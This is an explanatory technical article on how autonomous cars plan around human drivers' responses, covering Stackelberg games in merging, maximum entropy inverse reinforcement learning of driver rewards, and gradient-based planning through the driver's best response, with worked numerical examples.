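# Robot planning with human rewards learned by inverse reinforcement learning: how robot cars predict, influence and learn from human drivers

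## What does it mean for a robot car to plan around a driver's response?

Planning with a learned human reward is a robotics technique, mostly from research on autonomous cars, for choosing a robot's actions near people. Engineers first record a person driving. They then fit a reward function, which is a formula that scores situations and actions, so that the person's driving looks like an attempt to score highly. This is called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). The robot car then chooses its manoeuvres assuming that a nearby driver will respond to each one in whatever way scores highest under the formula.

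Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) set out the technique for cars in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*. Because the driver's response depends on what the robot does, the planner can choose a manoeuvre for its effect on the driver. Their robot merged in front of a driver to slow them down, and at an intersection it backed up slightly so that the driver would go first. Nobody had programmed these manoeuvres as signals. Whether real drivers respond as the formula predicts has to be tested. Learning what drivers want is also more complicated when they are reacting to a robot, because their behaviour reflects both what they want and what the robot has pushed them into.

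### A merge, planned two ways

Suppose a robot car on a highway needs to move into the lane on its left, where a person is driving a little way behind it. A conventional planner first predicts the person's path over the next few seconds, then treats that path as fixed and looks for a route that keeps clear of it. If it predicts that the person will hold their speed, the space in front of them is too small, and the robot slows down to merge behind them.

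The other kind of planner computes a separate prediction for every manoeuvre it considers. For example, it predicts that the person will drive on if the robot stays in its lane, but will probably brake and open a space if the robot edges over. In a poster by Sadigh and colleagues, the car merges behind the driver when its planner models the driver as a moving obstacle, but merges ahead when its planner models the driver's response and predicts braking.

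*Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?* (2025) points out that predicting first and planning afterwards simplifies both design and testing, and *INTERACT* (2026) describes this order as still predominant in modular driving systems. But this order makes cars cautious. In dense traffic, there may be no gap that stays open unless another driver cooperates, and *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (Dragan, 2017) describes cars that never get to merge or that get stuck at four-way stops. Roboticists call a robot frozen when its planner finds every way forward unsafe.

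Researchers disagree about whether this caution makes the robot car safe. *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018) calls the moving-obstacle approach physically safe, though defensive and opaque. *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (Fisac, Bronstein and colleagues, 2018) says it can also be unsafe, and *Planning Autonomous Vehicle Maneuvering in Work Zones Through Game-Theoretic Trajectory Generation* (2026) says the same about merging and overtaking. The second view seems right for merges, because a prediction that leaves out the robot's own effect on the driver is most likely to fail when the two cars are close together.

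*Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (2026) explains that planning around a driver's response is circular, because the robot needs a prediction in order to plan and the prediction depends on the plan. One solution is to assume that everybody shares a single goal and compute one joint plan. Dragan's group tried this with 234 people who solved route-finding puzzles online together with a robot avatar. The teams finished significantly faster when the robot recomputed the joint plan after each human move than when it kept its original plan. The people and the robot shared a goal in these puzzles, but a driver in the next lane has their own destination, and Dragan uses game theory for that case.

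### The interaction as a game

The state, x, is a description of the scene at one moment. Sadigh, in *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, includes in it the position, speed and heading of each car, together with the boundaries of the road and its lanes. An action, u, is a setting of the controls, in this case a steering angle and an acceleration. Write u_R for the robot's action and u_H for the human's. Both cars act in every time step, and the two actions jointly produce the next state:

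x(t+1) = f(x(t), u_R(t), u_H(t))

The function f is ordinary physics. Sadigh's (2017) doctoral dissertation, *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*, uses a simple version that treats each car as a point with a heading. The same steering input changes the heading faster at higher speed, and friction slows the car in proportion to its speed.

Each agent also has its own reward function, r_R(x, u_R, u_H) for the robot and r_H(x, u_R, u_H) for the human. Each function is a weighted sum of features. A feature measures something the agent may care about, such as the distance to another car, and its weight sets how much it counts. Both agents' actions appear in both functions, which makes the situation a game. The robot's reward for moving over depends on whether the driver brakes, and the driver's reward for holding speed depends on whether the robot moves over. The two rewards overlap, since neither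 agent wants a crash, but they are not the same. Both agents can see the cars but don't know each other's weights, so Sadigh's model in its full form is a game with hidden information.

A planner also needs a horizon, the number of steps N over which it adds up reward. The robot's total, R_R, is the sum of r_R over those N steps, and R_H is the corresponding sum for the driver. In receding-horizon planning, also called model predictive control, the robot finds the best sequence of N actions, carries out only the first, observes what happened, and plans again from the new state. The robot can therefore correct a wrong guess about the driver at the next step, but each plan still ignores what happens after the horizon. According to Fisac and colleagues, such planners tend to plan about one second ahead. Their own trajectory planner used five steps of 0.1 seconds each.

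### What the robot gains by moving first

A table with two options for each car is enough to introduce the game theory. The robot can move over now, or wait and merge behind. The driver can slow down or hold speed, much like the choice to yield or block that *A Repeated Game Freeway Lane Changing Model* (2020) gives a driver in the target lane. The numbers below are invented, and each cell lists the robot's reward first and the driver's second.

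| | Driver slows | Driver holds speed |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot moves over** | 3, 1 | −8, −8 |
| **Robot waits** | 0, 2 | 1, 3 |

An agent's best response is the action that gives it the highest reward, given the other agent's action. If the robot moves over, the driver's best response is to slow down, which gives the driver a reward of 1 instead of −8. If the robot waits, the driver's best response is to hold speed, which gives a reward of 3 instead of 2.

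A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. This table has three. In the first, the robot moves over and the driver slows, which gives the robot 3. In the second, the robot waits and the driver holds speed, which gives the robot 1. In the third, both choose at random, with the robot moving over one time in ten and the driver slowing three times in four. The robot then averages 0.25, and in one encounter in forty it moves over while the driver holds speed, which gives it −8.

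In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to an action, and a follower sees it and chooses the best response. If the robot leads, moving over makes the driver slow and gets the robot a reward of 3, while waiting lets the driver hold speed and gets it 1, so the robot moves over. If the driver leads and commits to holding speed, the robot gets −8 for moving over and 1 for waiting, so it waits. The conventional planner in effect plays this driver-led game whether or not the driver has committed to anything. It predicts that the driver will hold speed, treats that as fixed, and picks the robot's better action. Fisac and colleagues observe that planning around the driver's response reverses the roles, making the robot the leader.

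In the merging table, moving first only settles which equilibrium the two cars reach, but commitment can achieve more. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) describes a game with a single equilibrium, in which the first player gets a reward of 1. She gets 2 if she commits in advance to the action that would otherwise always be worse for her, because this changes the other player's best response. The commitment must be binding, and the other player must see it. Merely announcing the action does nothing, because the other player expects her to back out. *Leadership games with convex strategy sets* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2010) proves that in a two-player game where the leader can commit to a randomised strategy, the leader's rewards are at least as high as in the Nash equilibria of the same game without a leader. Most of the paper's conclusions fail with three or more players,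 and a highway usually has more than two.

Pushing in is not always the robot's best choice, either. *When Should a Leader Act Suboptimally?* (2023) describes an experiment with an autonomous car and a human driver who wants to turn left at an intersection. The car's reward is 2 if it proceeds and the driver stops, −8 if both proceed, and 0 if it stops. These rewards are similar to the robot's in the merging table. But the driver's reward is 1 for proceeding in front of a car that proceeds and 0 for stopping, so the driver will proceed even if the car commits to proceeding. The car would then get −8, so its best fixed commitment is to stop. The best commitment therefore depends on the driver's reward, and a robot that has the wrong one may commit to a manoeuvre that the driver will not make room for.

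### Why the researchers did not solve the full game

Sadigh and Dragan give the same three reasons against having the robot compute a Nash equilibrium of the driving game and play its part in it.

One reason not to solve the full game is computation. Conitzer notes that even for two players and a plain table of rewards, finding a single Nash equilibrium belongs to a class of problems (PPAD-complete) for which computer scientists generally give up on an efficient algorithm. Driving adds continuous controls and hidden rewards, and in 2017 Sadigh knew of no method that could handle the continuous version. More recent work suggests that the full game is no longer out of the question where an approximate answer is enough. In *Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving* (2026), each car in turn computes a best response to the others' current plans, and under stated conditions the process settles near an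 equilibrium. *A Real-Time Generalized Nash Equilibrium Framework for Interaction-Aware Autonomous Driving* (2026) aims to compute equilibrium plans fast enough for driving.

Then there is the number of equilibria. If the two rewards differ, Dragan argues, the game will have many, and even a complete list would not reveal which one the person has in mind. The merging table shows how this goes wrong. The robot can play its part in the equilibrium where it moves over while the driver plays theirs in the equilibrium where it waits, and both of them get −8. (Not every game has this trouble. The intersection game has only one equilibrium, and in it both parties randomise.)

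The remaining reason is that people "do not solve games in everyday tasks when they are not playing chess", as Sadigh puts it. The survey *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) likewise states that drivers do not reason with unlimited strategic depth. It also reports that in Kita's study of highway merging, a game-theoretic model explained what drivers did better than a rule with a fixed minimum gap. This is compatible with limited strategic depth. Drivers evidently anticipate one another, but it is doubtful that they follow the chain of "they expect that I expect" to its end, and faster computers in the robot would not change how drivers reason.

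### The simplified model and its assumptions

The replacement keeps both reward functions and gives the driver a much simpler part to play. Let u_R and u_H now stand for whole sequences of N actions. For any robot plan, the model driver's best response is

BR(u_R) = the u_H that maximises R_H(x, u_R, u_H)

and the robot chooses the u_R that maximises R_R(x, u_R, BR(u_R)). Control engineers call a system like this underactuated, because the robot steers its own car directly and can move the other one only through the driver's response. It is a Stackelberg game with the robot as leader, and it rests on four assumptions:

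- Engineers learn the driver's reward beforehand, and the planner treats that estimate as the truth, with the same weights for every driver.
- The horizon is short.
- The driver knows the robot's plan over that horizon. Sadigh starts from a driver who extrapolates from what the robot has done so far, then sets the extrapolation equal to the robot's actual plan, on the ground that a short horizon leaves little to guess.
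- The driver takes the plan as given and does not try to influence the robot.

Fisac and colleagues consider it realistic for a driver to know the robot's plan only over very short horizons, but drivers affect each other over several seconds when they merge or overtake. It is therefore implausible that the driver knows the robot's plan for the whole manoeuvre, but a plan with a shorter horizon leaves out how the manoeuvre ends.

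The assumption that the driver never tries to influence the robot matters even more, because the leader's advantage depends on it. Conitzer's leader cannot back out, but a receding-horizon robot can, because it replans at every step. In the merging table, a driver who understood this might hold speed and wait for the robot to give up the merge, since 1 is better than −8. The model cannot represent such a driver. Sadigh concedes that it would not work well in adversarial scenarios but defends it as useful enough for day-to-day tasks. Fisac and colleagues object that it can make the robot undesirably aggressive, and their own planner models more of the game.

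A model with a fixed leader may also suit merging poorly. *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving (MAEAD)* (2026), another survey, recommends the Stackelberg form where one party clearly commits first, but it lists lane merging among the situations that suit a Nash equilibrium, where both parties adjust to each other. *Automated Lane Merging via Game Theory and Branch Model Predictive Control* (2023) allows for uncertainty about who leads by considering two Stackelberg solutions, one with the robot leading and one with it following.

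## How is the driver's reward learned from demonstrations?

Before the planner can compute a best response, it needs the driver's reward function. Engineers write the form of this function by hand and use recorded driving only to set the weights. In Sadigh's dissertation the reward is a weighted sum of five features:

r_H(x, u_R, u_H) = w · φ(x, u_R, u_H) = w1φ1 + w2φ2 + w3φ3 + w4φ4 + w5φ5

- φ1 measures closeness to the edges of the road. It is proportional to exp(−c·d²), where d is the distance to the edge and c is a hand-picked constant, so it is large at the edge and fades quickly further in.
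- φ2 has the same bell shape, centred on the middle of the lane.
- φ3 is (v − v_max)², where v is the driver's speed and v_max is the speed limit.
- φ4 measures how closely the car points along the road.
- φ5 measures closeness to the robot car. It is a bell-shaped bump that is longer along the robot's heading than across it, so a driver five metres behind the robot registers more strongly than one five metres to its side.

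A negative weight means the driver avoids what the feature measures. We would expect negative weights on φ1, φ3 and φ5, and positive weights on the other two.

Only φ5 involves the robot. If the model driver brakes when the robot edges over, it does so because staying close would reduce its reward through φ5 more than slowing down reduces it through φ3. The formula has no term for courtesy, annoyance or whose turn it is, and more driving data cannot add one.

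### From a reward to a probability

Finding the weights is hard because many different sets of weights fit the same driving. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that setting every weight to zero makes any behaviour optimal, since all trajectories then score the same. People are also inconsistent, so there may be no useful set of weights that makes everything a driver did exactly optimal.

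Ziebart and colleagues model the driver with a probability distribution over trajectories that must reproduce the average feature values in the recordings. For example, if the recorded driver kept a certain average distance from other cars, the model driver must keep the same average distance. Many distributions meet this requirement, so they choose the one with the highest entropy. It is the most spread out and therefore adds the fewest assumptions beyond this requirement.

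The formula follows from a standard constrained maximisation. Let Φ be the features added up over a trajectory. The problem is to maximise the entropy −∫P log P, subject to two constraints: P must integrate to one, and the average of Φ under P must equal the recorded average. Attach a multiplier w to the constraint on the features and set the derivative to zero. The result is log P = w·Φ + constant, and w·Φ is just the driver's total reward R_H. The multipliers therefore turn out to be the reward weights, and

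P(u_H | x0, u_R, w) = exp(R_H(x0, u_R, u_H)) / ∫ exp(R_H(x0, u_R, ũ_H)) dũ_H

Here x0 is the starting state, and ũ_H runs over every control sequence the driver could have chosen, while the robot's sequence u_R stays fixed. Two trajectories with the same reward are equally likely, and a trajectory whose reward is 1 higher than another's is about 2.7 times as likely. The model driver therefore almost always picks an option that is much better than the rest, and picks almost at random when the options are about equally good.

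To fit the model, a program looks for the weights that make the recorded trajectories most probable. At each step it compares the recorded features with the average features under the current weights. If the model driver gets closer to other cars than the real one did, the program makes w5 more negative. It stops when the two sets of averages match. (The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes the method as finding a distribution over reward functions. In the 2008 version the distribution is over trajectories, and the fit returns a single set of weights.)

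The integral in the denominator is hard to compute. Ziebart and colleagues worked on route choice, where the options are at least countable. They had over 100,000 miles of location data from 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh, on a network of more than 300,000 road segments. A program can efficiently add up the probabilities of routes through such a network by working backwards from the destination, but they still included only reasonably good routes to save time. On average, the model's most likely route shared 79% of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 72% for a prediction based on travel time alone.

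Steering and acceleration are continuous, so the program can't list every possible control sequence and add up the scores. Five time steps with two controls each make a sequence of ten numbers. Even with only ten settings for each number, there would be ten billion sequences, and the program would have to score them all again whenever it changed the weights.

### Replacing the integral with a local approximation

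Levine and Koltun (2012), in *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples*, found a way to avoid computing the integral directly, and Sadigh's driver model relies on their method. ("Inverse optimal control" is another name for IRL.) They approximate the reward only near what the driver actually did. Let u be the recorded control sequence, ũ any other sequence, and n the number of controls in each. The calculation has four steps.

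1. Compute the slope g, which is how fast the total reward changes as each recorded control changes slightly. Also compute the curvature C, the matrix of second derivatives (the Hessian).
2. Replace the total reward with its second-order Taylor expansion around the recording: R(ũ) ≈ R(u) + (ũ − u)ᵀg + ½(ũ − u)ᵀC(ũ − u).
3. Put this expression into the integral. If the reward curves downwards in every direction, the integrand has the shape of a Gaussian bell curve, and its integral has an exact formula. R(u) appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels.
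4. Take the logarithm, which gives log P ≈ ½gᵀC⁻¹g + ½log|−C| − (n/2)log 2π.

The term ½gᵀC⁻¹g is zero if the recorded driving is at a peak of the reward, where the slope is zero, and negative otherwise. The term ½log|−C| grows as the peak gets sharper, because small departures from the recorded driving would then have reduced the driver's reward more. The best weights therefore put the recording near the top of a sharp peak. A program can compute both terms from derivatives at a single trajectory. The computing time grows with the cube of the trajectory's length, or only in proportion to its length if the program also treats the car's dynamics as linear.

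This is also why the driver does not have to be optimal overall. Levine and Koltun give the example of a skilled driver who takes every turn perfectly but follows a longer route than necessary. The exact likelihood compares the recorded driving with the shorter route too, so the fit has to distort the weights to explain why the driver didn't take it. The approximation compares the recorded driving only with slight variations of itself, so the shorter route doesn't affect the fit. In a simulated navigation task, their method recovered the correct behaviour from examples that were only locally optimal, while ordinary maximum entropy IRL did not, however many examples it had.

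But the approximation ignores useful information when the driver did choose well overall, and this matters for merging. Suppose a driver brakes to let the robot in, when speeding up to get past would also have been sensible. The fit uses how hard the driver braked, but not the fact that they braked instead of speeding up. A robot deciding whether to merge needs to predict which of the two a driver will do. Huang, Wu and Lv (2020), in *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also doubt that local optimality holds in real driving.

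The method also needs smooth features, because it uses their derivatives. Sadigh's bell-shaped features are suitable, but a feature that equals 1 in a collision and 0 otherwise is not. The reward must also curve downwards around the recorded trajectory, or the logarithm of |−C| may be undefined. Levine and Koltun therefore start the calculation with an extra feature that makes the reward curve downwards everywhere, then reduce that feature's weight to zero.

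### A worked example with one speed

If the driver chooses only one number, the whole calculation fits on a few lines. Let a be how far the robot moves into the driver's path, from 0 to 1, and let v be the driver's speed as a share of their normal preferred speed. Suppose that the driver's reward is

r_H = −w1(v − 1)² − w2(v − (1 − a))²

These two weights belong to this example and not to the five features above. The w1 term penalises the driver for departing from their preferred speed, and the w2 term penalises them for not slowing down to make room. Setting the derivative with respect to v to zero gives the best response:

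v* = 1 − s·a, where s = w2/(w1 + w2)

The value of s measures how strongly the driver slows in response to the robot. A driver with s = 0 ignores the robot, and a driver with s = 1 slows to 1 − a.

Rearranging the reward gives −(w1 + w2)(v − v*)², plus a term that does not contain v and so cancels out of the probability. Under the maximum entropy formula, the driver's speed then follows a normal distribution with mean v* and variance 1/(2(w1 + w2)). Levine and Koltun's approximation is exact here because the reward is quadratic.

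Now suppose that the robot moves over by a = 0.4 many times, and that the driver's speeds average 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.1. The mean gives 0.8 = 1 − 0.4s, so s = 0.5 and the two weights are equal. The variance is 0.01, so w1 + w2 = 50, and each weight is 25. A standard deviation of 0.2 would give the same s but weights of 6.25 each, because the mean determines the ratio of the weights and the variance determines their sum.

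A planner that assumes a best response uses only the ratio of the weights, so it makes the same prediction for the steady driver as for the erratic one, although merging in front of the erratic one is riskier. Some models describe the driver's consistency with a separate number that multiplies the whole reward. Driving data cannot separate that number from the size of the weights, because doubling one and halving the other leaves every probability unchanged. *Game-Theoretic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Modeling Competitive Human Driving* (Song, 2026) therefore omits the separate number and lets the size of the weights represent consistency.

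In this example, the fit can also go wrong without any sign of trouble. If the robot never moves over, a is always 0 and the average speed is 1 whatever s is, so the recordings contain no information about yielding. The recordings might also mix two kinds of driver in equal numbers, one always driving at 0.7 and the other at 0.9. The mean is still 0.8 and the standard deviation is still 0.1, so the fit again returns s = 0.5, which matches neither kind because their true values of s are 0.75 and 0.25. *Expressing Diverse Human Driving Behavior with Probabilistic Rewards and Online Inference* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2020) handles such mixtures by learning a distribution of reward functions instead of a single one.

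### One driver among scripted cars

Sadigh's demonstrations came from one person driving in a simulator among several autonomous cars. Those cars followed precomputed routes, so the driver could not change where they went.

The other car's actions were fixed in these recordings, which helps with fitting the reward because the likelihood treats them as fixed. If the driver slowed down as a car moved over, the slowing cannot have caused the car to move over. The data can therefore show how much room the driver keeps and how much they slow down when a car gets in the way, provided that some of the routes brought a car close enough.

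The demonstrations don't show how a person treats a car that reacts to them, because the other cars in the simulator were scripted. Holding speed until a merging car gives up, for example, would never work against a scripted car, and a driver who noticed that would have no reason to try it. The planner assumes that the driver takes the robot's plan as given. This was true in the simulator, so the demonstrations can't be used to test whether it is true on a road.

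One person's weights are also unlikely to suit everybody. Levine and Koltun applied a more flexible version of their method to sixteen 13-second simulator recordings of aggressive, evasive and tailgating driving. The learned rewards clearly differed, with the aggressive driver's high just in front of other cars and the tailgater's high just behind them. The aggressive reward led to an average speed of 158.1 km/h, almost identical to the human's 158.2. The tailgater's reward matched the human less closely, averaging 97.5 km/h against 115.3.

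Sadigh acknowledges that the features and the scripted cars were simple, but argues that the learned model was good enough for the planner to influence people as intended. This is a reasonable defence of the planner but weaker evidence that the learned weights are correct, because almost any driver will brake for a car that cuts in close, and many sets of weights predict this.

### Recordings of real driving

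Researchers have since moved largely to data from real vehicles, though not all of it involves interaction. Rosbach, James and colleagues at Volkswagen (*Driving with Style*, 2019) learned a reward from people driving a prototype car on real streets. They recorded static environments and switched off the car's recognition of other objects, so their reward weights cover lane position and comfort but not other drivers. Sun and colleagues used recordings from public roundabouts but picked 270 trajectories in which the drivers interacted little with anyone else.

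Huang and colleagues did include interaction. They used a public dataset, NGSIM, with the trajectories of nearly 3,000 vehicles on a 640-metre stretch of US Highway 101. They cut each driver's trip into five-second scenes and learned separate weights for each driver from 35 of them. They also dropped the local approximation. For every scene, a program generates about 30 candidate trajectories that combine different target speeds with staying in the lane or changing it. A sum over the candidates then replaces the integral:

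P(recorded trajectory) ≈ exp(R of the recorded trajectory) / Σ exp(R of each candidate)

Unlike Levine and Koltun's method, this method uses the driver's choice between lanes as evidence about the reward. It also allows features that aren't smooth, such as Huang and colleagues' collision feature, which is either 1 or 0. However, the learned weights depend on which candidates the program generates.

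Real traffic, unlike the scripted cars, also makes it hard to score candidates that the driver did not choose, because no recording shows what the surrounding cars would have done in response. Huang and colleagues have the surrounding cars repeat their recorded movements until a gap becomes too small, then switch to a standard car-following formula. The fitted reward therefore depends partly on assumed reactions, which they concede may introduce some bias.

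*Learning Side-by-Side Navigation for Personal Mobility Vehicles from Human Drivers* (2026) takes the opposite approach for pairs of small vehicles travelling side by side. It scores every candidate against the partner's recorded future, so that a prediction model's errors do not affect the learned weights. But the partner was responding to what the driver actually did, and might have moved differently if the driver had chosen another candidate. Neither approach solves this problem, which is worst in close encounters, where the partner's reaction matters most.

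Recordings can leave out situations that the planner must handle. In the same work, the drivers were almost always cruising, but the planner also had to start from rest and slow down for obstacles. A quarter of the 900 training samples therefore came from moments below 0.6 metres per second, because a reward fitted without slow driving would not penalise standing still. Highway data presumably has a similar gap for the tightest merges, which most drivers avoid.

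Companies have the largest datasets. Lee, Tomov and colleagues (2022) trained a maximum entropy planner, DriveIRL, on more than 500 hours of expert driving in Las Vegas. Tomov, Lee and colleagues (2025), at the self-driving company Motional, used 1,360 hours to train *TreeIRL*. A neural network replaces the weighted sum of features, and the training treats the candidate trajectory closest to the human's as the correct choice. They found that most of DriveIRL's candidates accelerated or braked too much for the situation, so they generate candidates with a tree search instead. They tested the planner on more than 500 miles of autonomous driving around Las Vegas.

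These industrial systems use the learned reward to score the robot car's own trajectories, so that it drives more like a person, whereas Sadigh's planner uses the reward to predict how a human driver will respond to the robot. A reward that produces comfortable driving in Las Vegas may still predict poorly whether the driver in the next lane will brake.

Researchers also still collect demonstrations in simulators. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026) applies IRL to data from 47 people who played a highway overtaking game. A simulator lets researchers put many people in the same situation, but its rules can affect the results. In this game, players earned points at a rate that rose with the square of their speed, so any preference for speed that IRL learns from them comes partly from the scoring.

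Song's work comes closest to the merging problem. It uses the highD dataset, which *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility* (2026) describes as about 110,000 vehicle trajectories recorded by drones above six German highways. Song extracts 586,031 training samples from moments when one driver could cut into a tight gap in front of another. The model is a game in which one driver cuts in or stays and the other yields or maintains speed, and IRL supplies the weights for both drivers. In three of the four versions, Song simplifies the game by giving a cut-in the same value whether or not the other driver yields. The predicted reaction then has no effect on the decision to cut in, even though drivers in the recordings often react to each other.

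## How does the planner work out what the robot should do?

Once the driver's weights are fixed, planning becomes one optimisation problem inside another. The robot looks for the plan u_R that maximises its reward R_R(x0, u_R, u_H*(x0, u_R)), where x0 is the current state and u_H*(x0, u_R) is the driver's best response to that plan.

The robot's plan affects its reward directly, for example because hard steering is uncomfortable, and indirectly, by changing what the human driver does. Mathematicians call this a bilevel problem.

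Sadigh notes that predicting the driver requires solving an optimisation problem. There is no general formula for u_H*, so the planner has to solve the driver's problem again for every robot plan it considers. By contrast, in a textbook underactuated system, such as a pole hinged to a motor-driven cart, a short physical formula gives the motion of the part that has no motor.

*On Differentiating Parameterized Argmin and Argmax Problems with Application to Bi-level Optimization* (Gould, Fernando and colleagues, 2016) describes three general approaches. If the inner problem has a formula for its solution, like v* = 1 − s·a in the running example, the planner can substitute the formula and solve an ordinary problem. Otherwise it can replace the inner problem with equations that the solution must satisfy, or it can improve the outer plan by gradient steps, solving the inner problem at each one.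 Sadigh's planner uses gradient steps, though several newer planners use the equations.

### The gradient through the driver's response

The gradient tells the planner how much the robot's total reward would change if it changed each of its controls slightly. By the chain rule,

dR_R/du_R = ∂R_R/∂u_R + (∂R_R/∂u_H)(∂u_H*/∂u_R)

The first term is the direct effect, with the driver's actions held constant. The second is the influence term, which multiplies how much the robot's reward depends on the driver's actions by how much those actions change in response to the robot.

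Software can compute ∂R_R/∂u_R and ∂R_R/∂u_H automatically, because R_R is an explicit formula. The derivative of the response, ∂u_H*/∂u_R, is harder, because u_H* comes out of an optimiser. The planner could estimate it by changing each robot control a little and solving the driver's problem again. With five time steps and two controls, that would take ten extra solutions for every gradient. Implicit differentiation gets the same information from a single solution:

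1. At the best response, the driver's reward is at a peak, so its slope is zero: ∂R_H/∂u_H = 0 at u_H = u_H*(x0, u_R).
2. This is true for every robot plan, so the slope stays at zero as u_R changes. Differentiating with respect to u_R gives (∂²R_H/∂u_H²)(∂u_H*/∂u_R) + ∂²R_H/∂u_H∂u_R = 0.
3. Rearranging gives ∂u_H*/∂u_R = −[∂²R_H/∂u_H²]⁻¹ [∂²R_H/∂u_H∂u_R].

The last matrix measures how much the robot's move changes the slope of the driver's reward. The matrix with the inverse is the Hessian, which measures how sharply that reward falls away from its peak. A driver's response therefore changes a lot when the robot gives them a strong reason to change and they lose little by departing from what they were doing. Gould and colleagues point out that a computer needs to factorise the Hessian only once to get the derivatives for all the robot's controls. (In Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016),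 in *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*, the two matrices appear in the opposite order. The order above follows from step 2, and it matters unless the matrices happen to commute.)

The influence term also makes the robot a leader in the game-theoretic sense. *A Data-Driven Structural Decomposition of Dynamic Games via Best Response Maps* (Rabbani, Mojahed and Nazari, 2026) shows that a planner that leaves it out finds a Nash equilibrium instead. In the paper's small example, two robots start at the same point and have one time step to move towards goals at 1 and −1. Each robot's objective penalises effort and any final separation other than 0.5. In the Nash equilibrium, each moves one third of the way to its goal. If the first robot included the influence term, it would move 0.4 and the second would move only 0.3.

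### The planning loop

At every time step, the planner does the following.

1. It observes the position, speed and heading of both cars, which gives x0.
2. It starts from a guess at the robot's next N actions. A natural guess is the previous plan, moved forward by one step.
3. It solves the driver's problem for that guess, which gives u_H*.
4. It computes the gradient of the robot's reward, including the influence term.
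5. It passes the gradient to an optimiser, L-BFGS, which returns an improved robot plan.
6. It repeats steps 3 to 5 until the plan stops improving or time runs out.
7. The robot carries out the first action of the plan, and the planner returns to step 1.

L-BFGS is a quasi-Newton method that uses recent gradients to estimate the reward's curvature, which usually gets it to a peak in far fewer steps than following the gradient alone. It is designed for problems without hard limits, so a limit such as maximum braking has to be added to the reward as a penalty. Sadigh and colleagues accordingly include features for the bounds on the controls in the driver's reward.

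### What the robot chooses in the running example

In the running example, the robot chooses how far to move into the driver's path, a, and the driver responds with a speed v. Suppose that the robot wants the driver to slow down but also prefers to stay out of the way:

R_R = −a² − v

Both of the driver's weights were 25, so s = 0.5. The second derivative of the driver's reward with respect to v is −2(25 + 25) = −100, and the mixed derivative with respect to v and a is −2·25 = −50. The formula for the derivative of the response gives −(−50)/(−100) = −0.5, the same value as differentiating v* = 1 − 0.5a.

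The direct term of the robot's gradient is −2a. The influence term is (−1)(−0.5) = 0.5, because the robot loses 1 for each unit of the driver's speed and the driver slows by half a unit for each unit that the robot moves over. The gradient is therefore

dR_R/da = −2a + 0.5

This is zero at a = 0.25. The robot moves a quarter of the way into the driver's path, the driver slows to 1 − 0.5·0.25 = 0.875, and the robot's reward is −0.9375. If it had stayed out of the way, its reward would have been −1.

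If the planner instead holds the driver's speed fixed at 1, the influence term disappears, the gradient is −2a, and the robot chooses a = 0. The robot's reward would still be higher if the driver slowed down, but its model doesn't include any effect of its own actions on the driver's speed. The two merges in the poster by Sadigh and colleagues differ for the same reason.

For other drivers, the same calculation gives a = s/2, and the driver slows by s²/2. If the planner estimates s = 1, the robot moves over by 0.5 and the planner predicts that the driver will halve their speed. If it estimates s = 0.25, the robot moves over by 0.125 and the predicted slowdown is about 3%. The robot therefore intrudes most on the drivers predicted to give way most. If the planner wrongly estimates s = 0.5 and the driver ignores the robot, the robot's reward is −1.0625, worse than if it had done nothing.

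### When the derivative is wrong or missing

The derivative formula holds only if the driver's reward is smooth enough to have second derivatives, the best response is not at a hard limit, and the Hessian is invertible.

A reward with a sudden change in slope breaks the first condition. If a penalty starts abruptly when the gap falls below five metres, the best response may be a gap of exactly five metres. The reward has no single slope there to set to zero, so the derivation fails at its first step.

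Hard limits tend to cause trouble where merging is difficult, because drivers brake hardest there. Suppose the driver in the running example cannot slow below 0.9 within the planning horizon. The driver reaches that speed when a = 0.2, and the robot cannot slow them further by moving over more. The formula, applied without the limit, still gives −0.5, so the robot moves to a = 0.25, where it predicts a speed of 0.875. The driver slows only to 0.9, and the robot's reward is −0.9625. Moving over only to a = 0.2 would have given a higher reward of −0.94.

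The Hessian has no inverse when the driver is indifferent between some combinations of actions. For example, braking early and braking late may lead to the same final position, and a reward that depended only on that position would not distinguish them. If the Hessian is close to having no inverse, the formula can return a very large derivative, and the planner will predict that a slight movement of the robot will have a huge effect on the driver. *Trajectory Optimization with Optimization-Based Dynamics* (Howell, Le Cleac'h and colleagues, 2022) suggests an approximate least-squares solution when the corresponding matrix in its method is not full rank. This gives the planner a usable derivative, but a driver with several equally good responses may not choose the one the planner predicts.

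Even when all three conditions hold, the formula can describe the wrong response. Gould and colleagues show that it works wherever the slope is zero, even at points that are not minima. In one of their examples, the function to be minimised has three points with zero slope, and one of them is a local peak. The formula correctly gives how that peak moves, which is useless to anyone who wants the minimum. Similarly, if a planner's inner solver stops at a poor response, the planner gets an accurate derivative of a response the driver would not choose.

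A driver's best response can also change abruptly. When the robot edges over, the driver may do best by speeding up to get past, until the robot has moved far enough that braking becomes better. At that point, a tiny change in the robot's plan switches the best response from speeding up to braking. The derivative on either side of this point describes how the driver adjusts their acceleration or braking, but not the switch between them. A planner that starts by predicting that the driver will speed up may therefore never find that a slightly bolder merge would make them brake.

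### Local optima and a single predicted response

The robot's own reward can also have several peaks, for example one for merging ahead of the driver and one for merging behind, separated by plans that would cause a collision. L-BFGS climbs towards a nearby peak, so the starting plan can determine whether the robot ends up ahead of the driver or behind. The usual remedy is to run the optimiser from several starting plans and keep the best result, though this takes more computation.

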